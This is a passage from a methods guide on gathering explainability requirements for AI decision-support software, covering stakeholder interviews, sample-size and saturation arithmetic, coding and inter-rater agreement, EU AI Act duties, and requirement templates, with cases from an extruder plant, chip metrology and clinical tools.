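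In the third part, the interviewer should say which level of autonomy the case assumes. The interviewer need not use the word "explanation" before introducing the list. If the operator says before hearing it that she would want to know why the software chose 42 rpm, the idea is more likely to be her own.

The interviewer should note which part of the interview each need came from. A need the operator described from last week's shift deserves more weight than one she picked from the list, unless she can also connect the listed need to an incident. If she takes more than twelve minutes to describe her incidents, the interviewer can let her continue and skip the sample explanations, which would fit easily into the survey.

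## Who should be asked, and how much detail does each role want?

To choose participants, a team can start from a single output, such as the recommendation to slow the screw. It lists the people who act on that output, supervise those who act on it, maintain the software, answer for the result or feel its effects. For the extruder, the list might look like this:

| Relation to the output | People | A question for them |
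|---|---|---|
| Act on it | Operators | What do you check before you change the speed? |
| Supervise | Team leaders | When an operator calls you over, what do you look at first? |
| Maintain the software | Process engineers, data lab | How would you notice that the predictions had got worse? |
| Answer for the result | Plant manager, safety officer | After a bad batch, what would you have to show, and to whom? |
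| Feel its effects | Quality inspectors, the next shift, customers | What reaches you when a setting was wrong? |

*The EU AI Act, Stakeholder Needs, and Explainable AI* (Hummel, Burden and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar list for software that helps an intensive care unit decide which patients to move when its beds are full. The software predicts how much longer each patient will need to stay, and a clinician makes the decision. According to the paper's table, developers want reliability and good performance, and hospital managers want a system that clinicians accept and the law permits. Clinicians want to understand the predictions and know when to rely on them. Patients want correct and fair decisions.

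The entry for patients is second-hand. Hummel and colleagues held a workshop with clinicians and machine-learning researchers, interviewed clinicians and followed one on a ward round, but they don't describe asking any patients. Patients surely want correct and fair decisions, but they might also want to know whether a doctor examined them before agreeing with the software, and a clinician may not think to mention that.

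### People who speak for others

Sometimes a team can only get second-hand answers. Intensive-care patients may be too ill to interview, and a regulator's wishes are mostly in published rules. Stand-ins give more useful answers about things they have seen, so an interviewer might ask a team leader, "What did the last operator who called you over want to know?" The notes should record who was speaking for whom.

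People who have held several roles need similar care. Heider and colleagues relied on two former operators for much of what they reported about operators at REHAU. An interviewer can cover one role at a time, starting with the person's present job, and ask when the person last did the earlier one. When sampling, the interviewer should count each person only under their present role, since promoted operators may not be typical of operators in general.

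Roles with only one or two holders need a different approach. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, advises dividing a population into groups whose members are interchangeable as sources of information. Anyone who knows something that nobody else knows, such as the one member of the data lab who keeps the prediction server running, is then a group of one, and the team has to interview that person rather than draw a sample. Colleagues will recognise this person's answers in any report even if the team removes the name, so the team should let the person check the notes before anyone else reads them.

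### How many people in each role?

For larger roles, a team can estimate how likely its interviews are to reveal a certain need. Let *p* be the share of people in the role who have the need and would mention it in an interview. If the team interviews *n* people from the role at random, the chance that at least one mentions the need is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one fifth and the team interviews four people, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

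| Interviews in the role | Need voiced by half | By a fifth | By a tenth | By a fifth, heard from two or more people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 36% | 19% | 4% |
| 4 | 94% | 59% | 34% | 18% |
| 9 | over 99% | 87% | 61% | 56% |
| 14 | over 99% | 96% | 77% | 80% |

Four interviews will therefore probably reveal a point that half the operators would raise, but could easily miss one that only a fifth would raise. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* likewise reports that small samples find only the most common themes. The last column matters because a single mention may be a mistake, or something the person thought the interviewer wanted to hear.

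The four interviews must all be in the same role. If they are spread over four roles, one in each, a need of this kind has only a 20% chance of coming up in its own role.

The formula also treats having a need and voicing it as the same thing. Van Rijnsoever separates the two, so the chance of hearing something depends on whether the person knows it and is willing and able to say it, and on whether the researcher recognises it. Suppose 40% of operators have trouble telling a faulty sensor from a real change in pressure, but only half of them would admit it. Then *p* is 20%. If, with better questions, three quarters of the operators who have this trouble would mention it, *p* rises to 30%, and four interviews have a 76% chance of revealing the need. With the old questions, the team would need about six interviews to do as well.

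When few people hold a role, the formula slightly underestimates the chance of hearing a need, because the team doesn't interview anyone twice. If a plant has ten operators and two of them would mention the need, four interviews have a 67% chance of including at least one of those two.

The formula underestimates how many interviews it takes to hear every need. Fourteen interviews give a 96% chance of hearing one particular need, but if there are ten such needs, independent of one another, the chance of hearing all ten is about 64%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 24 interviews.

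### When to stop

Researchers often stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) describes an earlier study of 60 interviews with female sex workers in West Africa. The first six interviews contained 70% of the 114 themes, and the first twelve contained 92%. The formula gives similar figures, 74% and 93%, for needs with a *p* of 20%. The match is partly luck, because real themes vary in how common they are.

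Twelve interviews may not be enough for a factory. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* reports that the researchers who found saturation at the twelfth interview described their sample as fairly homogeneous and their aims as focused. Twelve people from five roles would not fit that description, though twelve operators on similar lines might.

The percentages also leave out whatever nobody mentioned. The 92% is a share of the themes found in all 60 interviews, and Guest and colleagues point out that by this measure every study reaches 100% in the end. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, examined five sets of online interviews with patients and health-care providers. They had used 90% of their codes (the labels for what people said) after 15 to 23 interviews, but new codes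 kept appearing almost until the last interview, whether there were 30 interviews or 70. About half of these late codes came up in only one interview. Saturation came sooner in the studies with more structured questions, which isn't necessarily an advantage, because an interviewer who offers people a choice of three answers will soon stop hearing new ones.

One published rule, also described in the review of sample sizes, is to analyse an initial set of interviews, such as ten, and stop once three more in a row add nothing new. Those three interviews are weak evidence that no needs remain to be found. If a need with a *p* of 20% did not come up in the first ten, there is about a 50% chance that it won't come up in the next three either. The chance that it comes up in none of the thirteen is only about 5%, but for a need with a *p* of 10% that chance is about 25%.

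Guest and colleagues object to using such formulas to judge saturation, because the formulas assume a random sample and require researchers to know in advance how common each theme is. Most interview studies choose people deliberately. Van Rijnsoever compared random and deliberate selection in 1,100 simulated populations. When each population held about a hundred pieces of information and each source revealed less than a tenth of them on average, random selection generally took more than 1,000 interviews to find everything, while choosing only sources with something new to add took about 46. But the lower figure assumes that researchers already know which sources would add nothing and skip them. A short conversation can sometimes reveal this, but a team will still waste some interviews.

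The formula is still useful for planning because it shows what a small sample is likely to miss. A team can combine the two approaches by picking some operators at random from the shift roster, then adding a newcomer, someone on nights and someone known to distrust the software. It should not let a manager choose, because the manager may well send the most enthusiastic people.

A plant with time for twelve interviews might talk to six operators, two team leaders, two process engineers, the person who maintains the server and the safety officer. If each operator has a 20% chance (*p*) of mentioning a particular need, there is about a 74% chance that at least one of the six will mention it. If the plant has only two process engineers, the interviews will cover everyone in that role.

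### What "more detail" can mean

Someone who asks for "more detail" may mean any of three things:

- **Scope** is how much the explanation covers: one prediction, similar past cases, the whole model or the data it learned from.
- **Vocabulary** is whether it uses raw measurements and model terms or the concepts people use in their work.
- **Length** is how much there is to read.

With the toy model from earlier, an operator might read, "Slowing the screw to 42 rpm should lower the pressure from 134 to 127 bar." A version with wider scope is just as short: "On this line, each extra rpm usually adds 2 to 3 bar." A version in the model's vocabulary is about the same length: "At 42 rpm, rule A predicts 124 bar and rule B 133, with weights of 20 and 10." An interviewer could include all three among the sample explanations.

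Bersani and colleagues define four levels of explainability, which are mainly about scope. Their examples again involve the hospital robot, which also escorts patients.

| Level | What the system does | Hospital example | Extruder equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Ignores anything that might need explaining | None | Shows "42 rpm" and keeps no record of why |
| L2 | Recognises that someone needs an explanation and collects the relevant data | Sensors record positions, battery charge and fatigue | Stores the readings behind each recommendation |
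| L3 | Explains one situation (local explanation) | A doctor learns that inattention is the main cause of this patient's stress | Names the readings behind this recommendation |
| L4 | Explains behaviour on average (global explanation) | A system administrator learns that one setting hardly affects the robot's success | Shows how speed affects pressure across the line's range |

L2 is the most useful addition to the usual distinction between local and global explanations. A system can't explain yesterday's recommendation if nobody stored yesterday's readings, so a team has to decide what data to store before it designs a screen.

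The numbering could mislead people into treating L4 as the best level for everyone, but an average can be wrong for the case at hand. In the toy model, an extra rpm adds 2 bar where only rule A applies and 3 where only rule B does, so an operator who relied on an average would be slightly wrong in both places. The levels also don't specify how long an explanation should be or how technical its wording should be. A team could use them to ask which scope each role needs, then settle length and vocabulary separately.

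### Two kinds of engineer at Infineon

People who share a job title as broad as "engineer" can have different needs. *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (Mević and Krivić, 2026) reports interviews with four engineers at the chip maker Infineon about virtual metrology, software that predicts properties such as film thickness from sensor data so that the factory can skip some physical measurements. REHAU similarly plans to predict pressure rather than measure the product directly.

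Two participants were unit process engineers, who keep production running, and two were unit process development engineers, who work on new processes. Mević and Krivić describe their needs as follows:

| | Process engineers | Development engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What is wrong, and where should I look? | How does it reason, and can I trust it on unusual cases? |
| Time span | Differences from run to run | Performance over years |
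| Scope | One anomaly | The model as a whole |
| Uncertainty | An alert when the system needs checking | Confidence scores and signs of too little data |
| Other wishes | To know whether it noticed maintenance, a new recipe or a new product | To see what happens if a parameter changes |

The process engineers' wish about maintenance shows what a general list of explanation types can miss. If someone cleaned a machine overnight, a prediction based on last week's runs may be wrong even though the software applied the model correctly. An engineer needs to know whether the prediction accounts for the cleaning.

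The contrast between the roles is plausible, but four people are too few to establish it. If exactly two of the four wanted confidence scores for reasons unrelated to their jobs, there would still be a one-in-three chance that those two held the same role. The study also lists confidence measures and a basic knowledge of the algorithms as things participants in general wanted, before attributing them to the development engineers, so the roles may differ more in priorities than in needs. The interviews lasted only about 15 minutes, and one of the questions was "Would you like to know how AI systems make decisions?", which is easy to answer with a yes.

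Mević and Krivić also found that nobody asked for scores showing how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP, a popular post hoc technique, produces such scores. This is weak evidence against SHAP, since most of the engineers didn't use AI in their daily work and the list of questions included no example of SHAP's output, so they may never have seen such scores. The study is more convincing on what the engineers did ask for, such as a pointer to the fault, which a list of scores doesn't necessarily provide.

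### When experts know the words but can't use them

A team was developing software that uses scans to detect the early stages of cachexia, a dangerous loss of muscle and sometimes fat, in people with lung cancer. Researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy and showed them a SHAP explanation for an imaginary patient. The explanation listed measurements of organs, muscles and fat, with the weight of each in the decision.

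Seven of the clinicians had called an explanation essential, and four had called it nice to have. They most often said they wanted to see which features went into the decision, and the SHAP list showed them. Seven said they were familiar with the features, five were partly familiar, and one was not. But only two thought they could use the list to judge whether the software was right. Ten said they could not, and one didn't comment. The two who thought they could were specialists in nuclear medicine, who work with such scans.

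Some clinicians who said they were familiar with the terms knew little more than the names. An oncologist knows what a pancreas is but may not know what its measurements on a scan imply about early cachexia. The researchers suspected that some clinicians felt they were being tested and wanted to appear competent. An interviewer can reduce this problem by replacing "Do you know these terms?" with a task such as "One of these two explanations contains an error. Which one, and how can you tell?"

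The sample was small and not random, and it included only three nuclear medicine specialists. Nobody tested whether the two who were confident they could spot an error actually could. Even so, ten clinicians said they couldn't use the list, which is a serious warning to anyone planning to show it to clinicians like them. Those ten were experts on the disease, so "doctors" was too broad a role for this explanation.

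Translating the measurements into the reader's concepts might help. A treating doctor could read that the patient has lost muscle around the hips since the last scan, if the software has both scans and the comparison drove its decision. At REHAU, "the melt is hotter than usual near the die" might replace a sensor code and a temperature. But each translation adds a judgement about what counts as "usual", and someone who knows the process has to check it.

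### When roles want different things

The cachexia tool also shows that an explanation can suit one role and fail another. Nuclear medicine specialists could perhaps check the software's decision, but they don't treat these patients. The doctors who do would have to give patients a decision they couldn't explain, even though some wanted an explanation partly for their patients' sake. Adding the reasons to the specialists' report might not help, because one specialist expected colleagues to read mainly the conclusion.

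In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) discuss a stronger objection, that explanations useful to developers or auditors could be dangerous for untrained users. They reply that one explanation will almost never suit everyone and that different people will probably need different techniques. They thereby concede most of the objection, since their reply means that a team shouldn't give everyone the data scientist's screen. The reply also leaves open what happens when two people with different explanations have to work on the same problem.

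Interviewee A, the edge band supervisor at REHAU, had this problem in mind when objecting to personal settings. A reasonable answer is to show everyone the same short core (the recommendation, the main reason and any warning) and let each role open more detail. The team leader should also be able to see what the operator saw. Otherwise the two may argue about a recommendation because they saw different explanations of it.

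To settle the conflicts that remain, the team should ask what each person needs to do with the explanation and what goes wrong without it, rather than count votes. For example, twelve operators may want a warning to disappear after five seconds, while the one safety officer needs it to stay until somebody responds. If both needs are real, the warning could shrink after five seconds but stay visible.

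### Duties that no interview can waive

Some requirements come from the law, whatever people say in interviews. The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and on the deployer, which uses it professionally. The strictest rules are for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Hummel and colleagues compared these duties with the needs of the people around the intensive-care software:

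- The provider must analyse risks and reduce them (Article 9), make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output (Article 13) and design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14).
- The deployer must assign oversight to competent people, keep logs and tell individuals when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them (Article 26).
- Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use the system (Article 27).

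Hummel and colleagues found that the two lists don't match one to one. The Act contains little about what clinicians want beyond effective oversight, and it relies on the provider and the deployer to look after patients' interests. Patients can't change the system under either approach.

The Act therefore requires the provider to make the output interpretable even if every clinician interviewed says that explanations are a waste of time. But Article 13 doesn't specify whether to show a chart or a sentence, and Hummel and colleagues leave open how certain a prediction must be and how to present that certainty to doctors, managers and patients. Interviews can help answer these questions, so an interviewer can skip "Do you want to be able to question a prediction?" and ask, "What would make you question this one?"

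Hummel and colleagues suggest that SHAP can help meet Articles 9, 13 and 14 by letting clinicians examine a prediction critically. This may be true where the inputs are familiar, such as heart rate. The cachexia interviews suggest that a team should check this with the clinicians concerned before relying on SHAP as a safeguard.

Since that comparison, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which in Hummel and colleagues' assessment include the intensive-care software. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August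 2030. Other parts of the Act already apply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026, when a rule that chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI also took effect.

The extruder assistant may not be high-risk. Under the amended Act, software doesn't perform a safety function if its only purpose is to assist users, optimise performance or automate work. That seems to describe REHAU's plan, even at the level where the software controls the machine by itself. The assistant could be high-risk if the provider also intended it to prevent dangerous pressure. The amendment largely moves AI in machinery to the EU's separate machinery rules, and the Commission must add matching safety requirements to those rules by 2 August 2028. A lawyer would have to decide which rules apply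 to the finished product, and the safety officer would need to know the answer before anyone agreed to hide a warning.

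## How do answers become codes, and codes become requirements?

In half a minute, an operator answering an interview question can mention two needs, a condition, a dislike of charts and a guess about her colleagues. Before a developer can build anything from this answer, somebody has to code it, which means labelling passages with categories so that the team can compare and count what different people said.

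Suppose an interviewer asks the operator when a recommendation last surprised her, and she talks about the troubleshooting tool that REHAU already has. Here is an invented answer:

> "Last Tuesday it told me to slow the screw, twenty minutes after we'd switched granulate. I didn't know if it knew about the switch, so I left the screw alone and called my team leader. If it had told me what it was going by, I might have just done it. I'd want two sentences, though, not a chart. When the line's running normally, I don't want to read anything. The new people would probably want more."

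### Splitting and labelling the answer

The analyst first has to decide how many needs the answer contains. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider, 2026) suggests writing down the question the person wants answered, then splitting the passage if an answer would leave another question open. If the tool had told the operator that slowing the screw usually cures this defect, she would have known what the tool was relying on. She still wouldn't have known whether that held for the new granulate, so she has two needs.

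A single answer often expresses more than one need for explanation. Of the 4,495 app reviews that Obaidi and colleagues used to develop their categories, 2,185 expressed at least one such need. Of those, 786 (36%) expressed more than one, and one review expressed eight.

The analyst can then label each statement in five ways:

| Statement | Content | Audience | Situation | Level of detail | Strength of the wish |
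|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I didn't know if it knew about the switch, so I left the screw alone…" | Whether the recommendation allows for the new granulate | Herself | Soon after a change of granulate | Not stated | Strong: it changed what she did |
| "If it had told me what it was going by, I might have just done it" | The basis of the recommendation | Herself | A recommendation she doubts | Not stated | Tentative |
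| "Two sentences, though, not a chart" | Probably the basis | Herself | As above | Two sentences of text | Firm |
| "When the line's running normally, I don't want to read anything" | Any | Herself | Normal running | None | Firm |
| "The new people would probably want more" | Not stated | New operators | Not stated | More | A guess about others |

The analyst should leave the gaps as they are. The stakeholder didn't say how long a note about the granulate should be, and anyone who copies "two sentences" into that row is deciding for her. The third and fourth statements limit how the software may meet the needs in the other two, but don't express needs of their own.

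### Fixed lists and categories built from the data

An analyst can take the labels in the content column from an existing list (deductive coding) or create them by grouping similar statements from the transcripts (inductive coding).

The list of needs shown to staff at the German consulting company can also serve as a fixed list for coding answers. It is called the Droste taxonomy, after the lead author of *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*. It has five categories, four of which are divided into a total of eleven subcategories. The last column of the table below gives invented examples for the extruder.

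| Category | Subcategories | Needs in the survey (of 315) | Extruder example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Operation, navigation, tutorials | 159 | How do I reject a recommendation? |
| System behaviour | Unexpected behaviour, bugs and crashes, algorithm, consequences | 95 | Why does it want a slower screw? |
| Domain knowledge | Terminology, system-specific elements | 27 | What does "melt pressure" mean? |
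| Privacy and security | Privacy, security | 23 | Who can see that I ignored it? |
| User interface | None | 11 | Why has the pressure display moved? |

The list came from inductive coding. Three researchers marked which survey answers contained a need and noted possible categories while doing so. They turned these notes into the list, then two of them recoded all the answers with it and the third helped settle disagreements. All 315 needs fitted the list, which isn't surprising because the researchers had built it from the same answers.

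The operator's worry about the granulate is harder to code. A coder could call it "unexpected behaviour", because the recommendation surprised her, or "algorithm", because she wondered what had gone into it. Her other need, to know what the tool based its recommendation on, is also about the algorithm. If both get that label, they look like duplicates and the granulate disappears from the analysis. An analyst working from the transcripts might instead create a category such as "does it know about recent changes?" and find that other people's remarks about cleaning or a new recipe belong there too. The process engineers at Infineon had much the same worry about maintenance.

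However, inductive coding can't produce a category for something nobody mentioned. If no operator brings up privacy, the analysis will contain nothing about it, and the team may not notice. With a fixed list, the team can see that the privacy row is empty and ask whether operators don't care about it or the interviewer never gave them a chance to mention it. Inductive categories also depend more on who does the coding, which makes it harder to compare results between plants.

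Obaidi and colleagues combined the two methods. Their first version was a single hierarchy of 38 categories, and it soon ran into trouble. A complaint about a search bar that had moved after an update belonged under both updates and the user interface. They therefore gave every need four separate labels, for its connection to software updates, any unexpected behaviour, the feature concerned and the part of the system. This preserves more of each need, but the granulate would still slip through, because their time label covers only past updates and future plans for the software. (Their rules do allow a team to add its own subcategories.)

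For a dozen interviews at one plant, it seems best to build categories from the transcripts first and then check them against the Droste list for gaps. Once analysts have a list in mind, they tend to see what is on it, and participants are shown the list late for much the same reason.

### How far do two coders agree?

If one person codes everything, nobody can tell how much the result depends on that person. The usual check is for two people to code the same statements separately and compare. The percentage on which they agree is easy to calculate but too flattering, because they would agree on some by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

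kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 statements into two categories. Each puts 50 in each category, and they agree on 80. If they had sorted at random in those proportions, both would have chosen the first category for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of statements and the second for another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.6 is at the top of the "moderate" range.

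Coders can reach the same 80% agreement without agreeing on a single statement that fits the code. Suppose they are looking for statements about privacy, and each picks ten, with none in common. They still agree on the 80 statements that neither picked. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11.

Something close to this happened when three raters applied the finished scheme of Obaidi and colleagues to 3,185 passages from other app reviews. For the category of needs too vague to place anywhere else, pairs of raters agreed 98% of the time, but kappa (in a version for three raters) was only 0.25. The category received 102 votes across 81 passages, so at least 60 of those passages got a vote from only one rater. Kappa can also be low for common categories. It was 0.41 for "feature confusion", which at least one rater chose for 1,351 passages.

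Agreement on single labels also overstates agreement on whole needs. In an earlier test, two raters gave four labels to each of 104 reviews. They agreed on 314 of 416 labels (75%), but on all four labels for only 35 reviews (34%). The second figure is more relevant to the operator's answer, because a requirement can be wrong if any of its labels is wrong.

The disagreements are often more useful than the agreement score. For unexpected behaviour, all 23 disagreements were about whether a problem was unexpected, not what type it was, so the researchers clarified what counts as unexpected and left the types unchanged. They also recommend keeping both raters' original labels when a case remains unresolved.

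High agreement has limits as evidence too. The Droste team's kappa values ranged from 0.74 to 0.87, after the researchers had discussed examples until they agreed. This is good evidence that people trained together can apply the list consistently, but not that the categories help developers or that the coders understood the speaker. Two coders might both take "what it was going by" to mean sensor readings, when the operator wanted to know whether the tip came from a colleague. Kappa may also be calculated only on passages that coders have already recognised as needs, in which case a need that everyone overlooked doesn't lower it.

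Heider and colleagues report no coding scheme or agreement figure for the REHAU interviews. They paraphrase the answers under each of the seven questions, sort them by role and mark each with the interviewee's letter. Where people disagreed, they include both answers. This was sensible for four interviews, since readers can see who held which view, and an agreement figure such as kappa would have added little. But the interviews were in German and the paper paraphrases them in English, so readers can't judge how firmly anyone spoke. The format would also become unwieldy with forty interviews.

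### Merging duplicates without hiding disagreements

Suppose three other people at the plant made related remarks. A second operator wants to know "what it's basing that on". A team leader says operators often call after a change of material because they don't trust the tool then. A newcomer wants reasons on the screen every time because she would otherwise forget to look.

The second operator's remark repeats the first operator's tentative wish, so the analyst can merge them and record two sources. The team leader's remark supports the need about the granulate, but only second-hand. The newcomer disagrees with the first operator about when explanations should appear. The analyst should record both views, because a compromise such as "operators want occasional explanations" would describe neither.

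Merging takes judgement, and usually nobody checks it. At the consulting company, merging reduced 471 survey statements to the 364 distinct needs. Obaidi and colleagues acknowledge that there was no independent grouping to compare this with, so the number of wrong merges is unknown.

Setting priorities can also hide disagreements. *Integrating Participatory Social Innovation Into Requirements Engineering for AI Health Care Solutions* (Dantas, Cabrita and colleagues, 2026) describes RadioVal, a project testing AI that predicts from scans how breast cancers will respond to chemotherapy. The researchers drew on surveys, focus groups, workshops and interviews with 148 participants. Five experts from the project then rated each requirement as "must have" (2 points), "should have" (1), "could have" (0) or "will not have" (−1), and the average set its priority. If two experts say "must", one says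 "should" and two say "will not", the average is 0.6, which makes the requirement a "should have". Three votes for "should" and two for "could" give the same result, although those experts hardly disagree. A team that uses averages should therefore keep the individual votes.

The researchers merged duplicates and rejected requirements that were out of scope or not feasible, which reduced the list from 218 to 184. Of the 34 removed, 33 came from stakeholders, one came from regulations, and none came from the project's funding contract. This may be reasonable, since a contract contains fewer duplicates and impractical ideas than a workshop does, but counting removals by source still shows whose requests a project is dropping. A Polish organisation of young cancer patients asked for information about further care and clinical trials. The experts marked this request "will not have" because the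 project lacked the resources, but they kept it on the list, where anyone planning a later version can find it.

### Writing the requirement

*Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context* (Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues, 2025) offers a sentence template: as a (type of addressee), I want explanations about (an aspect) from (an explainer) in (a context). Its slots resemble those in the definitions by Köhl, Chazette and their colleagues. Each slot has questions to help the analyst, such as whether the information is really useful to the target group.

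They tried it on software that uses sensors to work out which phase a surgical operation has reached and sends the result to a tablet in the operating room. One existing requirement was that the system must catch errors and log "meaningful error messages". In the rewritten version, a surgeon wants such an error explained on a visual display, in an "intuitive and understandable framework".

The new version improves on the original by naming the surgeon, who needs something different from a programmer reading a log. But a tester can't measure "intuitive" any more than "meaningful". The context slot describes the desired presentation. A situation such as "during an operation, with both hands occupied" would have told a designer much more. The new version also leaves out catching and logging errors, so it should supplement the original requirement instead of replacing it.

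In the main trial, one analyst who had worked on the system's original requirements spent five and a quarter hours on the whole exercise. She made four existing requirements more specific and derived ten new ones. She took 130 minutes to become familiar with the template but only 30 minutes to fill it in. She found it clear and useful, but this is limited evidence because it comes from one person who already knew the system. She worked from existing documents, so the trial doesn't show how well the template captures what surgeons say in interviews.

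In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi and colleagues tell writers to avoid certain words, including "intuitive". They collected possible qualities of a good requirement from published work and three developers, then asked 20 practitioners to rate 21 of them and pick the five most and five least important. The resulting guideline has ten properties: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity (one demand per requirement), objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. Several overlap; for example, the instructions for clarity and readability both include writing short sentences. The most useful instruction is probably the one for completeness, which is to state the actor, the trigger, what the system does and the expected outcome.

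The practitioners also ranked correctness highly, but the researchers left it out because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement matches what the stakeholder needs.

The researchers built the guideline into a tool that uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to draft a requirement, score it on each property and suggest improvements. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time per requirement fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, or 23.5%. Everyone wrote by hand first, so practice may account for some of the difference. Even if all of it came from the tool, a team would save only about 43 minutes on a hundred requirements.

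Eighteen developers then rated the results, and their ratings showed no significant difference in how well written the requirements were or how easy they would be to implement. With so few raters, the study could have missed a modest difference. One of the worst tool-written requirements called for explanations to make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand, without specifying which parts were confusing or when to explain them. Newer models would probably write better sentences, but they can't identify which parts confused the user if the original complaint didn't include that information.

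Obaidi and colleagues also point out that a team can respond to a need in three ways: by answering the user directly, by adding an explanation to the software or by changing the software so that the question no longer arises. The third might suit the operator best. If the model used the type of granulate as an input, she would have less reason to worry about the switch. Suppose the plant has too few records for that, so the team decides on an explanation. The entry could combine the filled-in sentence with several fields that RadioVal kept for each requirement:

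| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | If the line has changed granulate in the past hour, the software must state next to each recommended setting whether the past runs behind it used the new granulate. |
| Rationale | An operator ignored a recommendation and called her team leader because she didn't know whether it allowed for the change. |
| Sources | Operator 1, lines 14–16; team leader 1, line 40 (speaking about operators) |
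| Disagreement | Operator 1 wants nothing to read during normal running; operator 3 wants reasons every time. |
| Still to confirm | The one-hour limit; whether "past runs" is what operator 1 meant |
| Status | Proposed |

The one-hour limit isn't in the transcript. The operator mentioned twenty minutes, but only because it had been that long on Tuesday. A testable requirement needs a number, so the analyst has to propose one and then check it with the people who know how long the line takes to settle.

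### Setting an acceptance test

An acceptance test determines whether the finished software meets the requirement. Programmers often write such tests as short scenarios with three parts, for the starting situation, the event and the expected result. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, propose generating explanations from these scenarios, and they note that each scenario is itself an acceptance test. For the operator's requirement, one might read:

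- **Given** that the line changed granulate 20 minutes ago, and that none of the past runs behind the recommendation used the new granulate,
- **when** the software recommends slowing the screw from 45 to 42 rpm,
- **then** the screen states next to the recommendation that those runs used a different granulate.

A second scenario should check that the note also appears correctly when the runs did use the new granulate, and a third should check that it does not appear when nothing has changed. Once a programmer has connected the steps to the software, a testing program can run all three scenarios automatically after every update.

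The software could pass these tests with a sentence that no operator understands. So the team could show ten operators two screens each, one for each version of the note, and ask whether the recommendation is based on runs with the material now in the machine. It might require at least nine operators to answer correctly both times. Like the nurses' threshold in the hospital example, nine is a choice, and the team should make it before seeing the results.

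### What gets lost on the way

Hedges are usually lost first when an answer becomes a requirement. The operator said that she "might" have followed the recommendation if she had known its basis, but a requirement is written with "must". The REHAU study has a similar shift between its answers and its summary, which says that "substantial numbers of operators will" listen to the software's suggestions and check its explanations, although none of the published answers estimates how many would. The summary also omits the letters that identify the interviewees, so a developer who reads only the summary can't tell whose impression it was.

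Conditions can get lost when someone shortens a requirement. A project team could easily drop "after a change of granulate" and keep only "show data source with recommendations". The operator would then see a note all day that she wanted only for an hour. Merging answers can also remove minority views. If eleven operators want explanations on request and a newcomer wants them every time, the specification may omit the newcomer's preference, although she may need the most help.

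Links to the transcript make these losses easier to repair. Dantas and colleagues give the example of a colleague who reads a requirement, checks the document it came from and objects that the health professionals in that discussion meant something else. The colleague can see from the author's name and the revision history whom to ask and what changed. But if a link leads to minutes or a paraphrase, the record may already be missing the "might".

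Nobody will follow every link, so the team should also take the written requirement back to the people it came from. RadioVal's researchers call this validation, as distinct from verification, which checks the finished system against the written requirements. They recommend doing it as soon as the first requirements exist and again when there is a prototype to try. The interviewer could show the operator a sketch of the note and ask whether she would still have called her team leader last Tuesday.

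## Can experts say what they need before they use the system?

An operator who is shown a sketch of the note about granulate has to imagine the line, the recommendation and her own doubts before she can say whether the note would help. In *Clinicians don't know what explanations they need*, Sporsem, Finserås and Strümke (2025) followed a project in which developers at a Norwegian hospital asked experienced clinicians to do something similar, and it didn't work.

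The developers were building an application around a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Cerebral palsy is a movement disorder caused by injury to the developing brain. The infants were in a screening programme because of complications during pregnancy or birth, and about nine in ten such infants do not have the condition. Few clinicians can make the assessment, and one described it as a "gut feeling" that comes from watching the child.

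The researchers held eight interviews with the developers and observed ten of their meetings. One researcher also spent 73 hours in the clinic, dressed in scrubs. Three clinicians tried the application on nine infants.

### A prediction with no reasons

The developers began by asking the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the system. They got little useful information, even with mock-ups. The clinicians found it hard to imagine the system, and they had real patients to think about.

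Building several explanations and testing them in a laboratory would have cost too much, so the developers decided to show clinicians predictions without explanations and see what questions they asked. The head of the clinic allowed this on condition that clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on further treatment.

**Infant 1.** The model estimated a risk of 1%. The clinicians had reached the same conclusion, so they shrugged and asked for nothing.

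**Infant 2.** The model again estimated 1%, but this time the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. Hanne, a specialist in the condition, planned to call the child back in three months. The model's certainty bothered her, and she asked whether she could see what it had seen in the video, to find out "if we are thinking alike". The developers concluded that she wanted something to compare with her own assessment. (In an earlier version of the paper, Hanne's request and a remark about agreeing with the model belong to one conversation about one infant. The contrast between the first two infants may therefore be neater on paper than it was in the clinic.)

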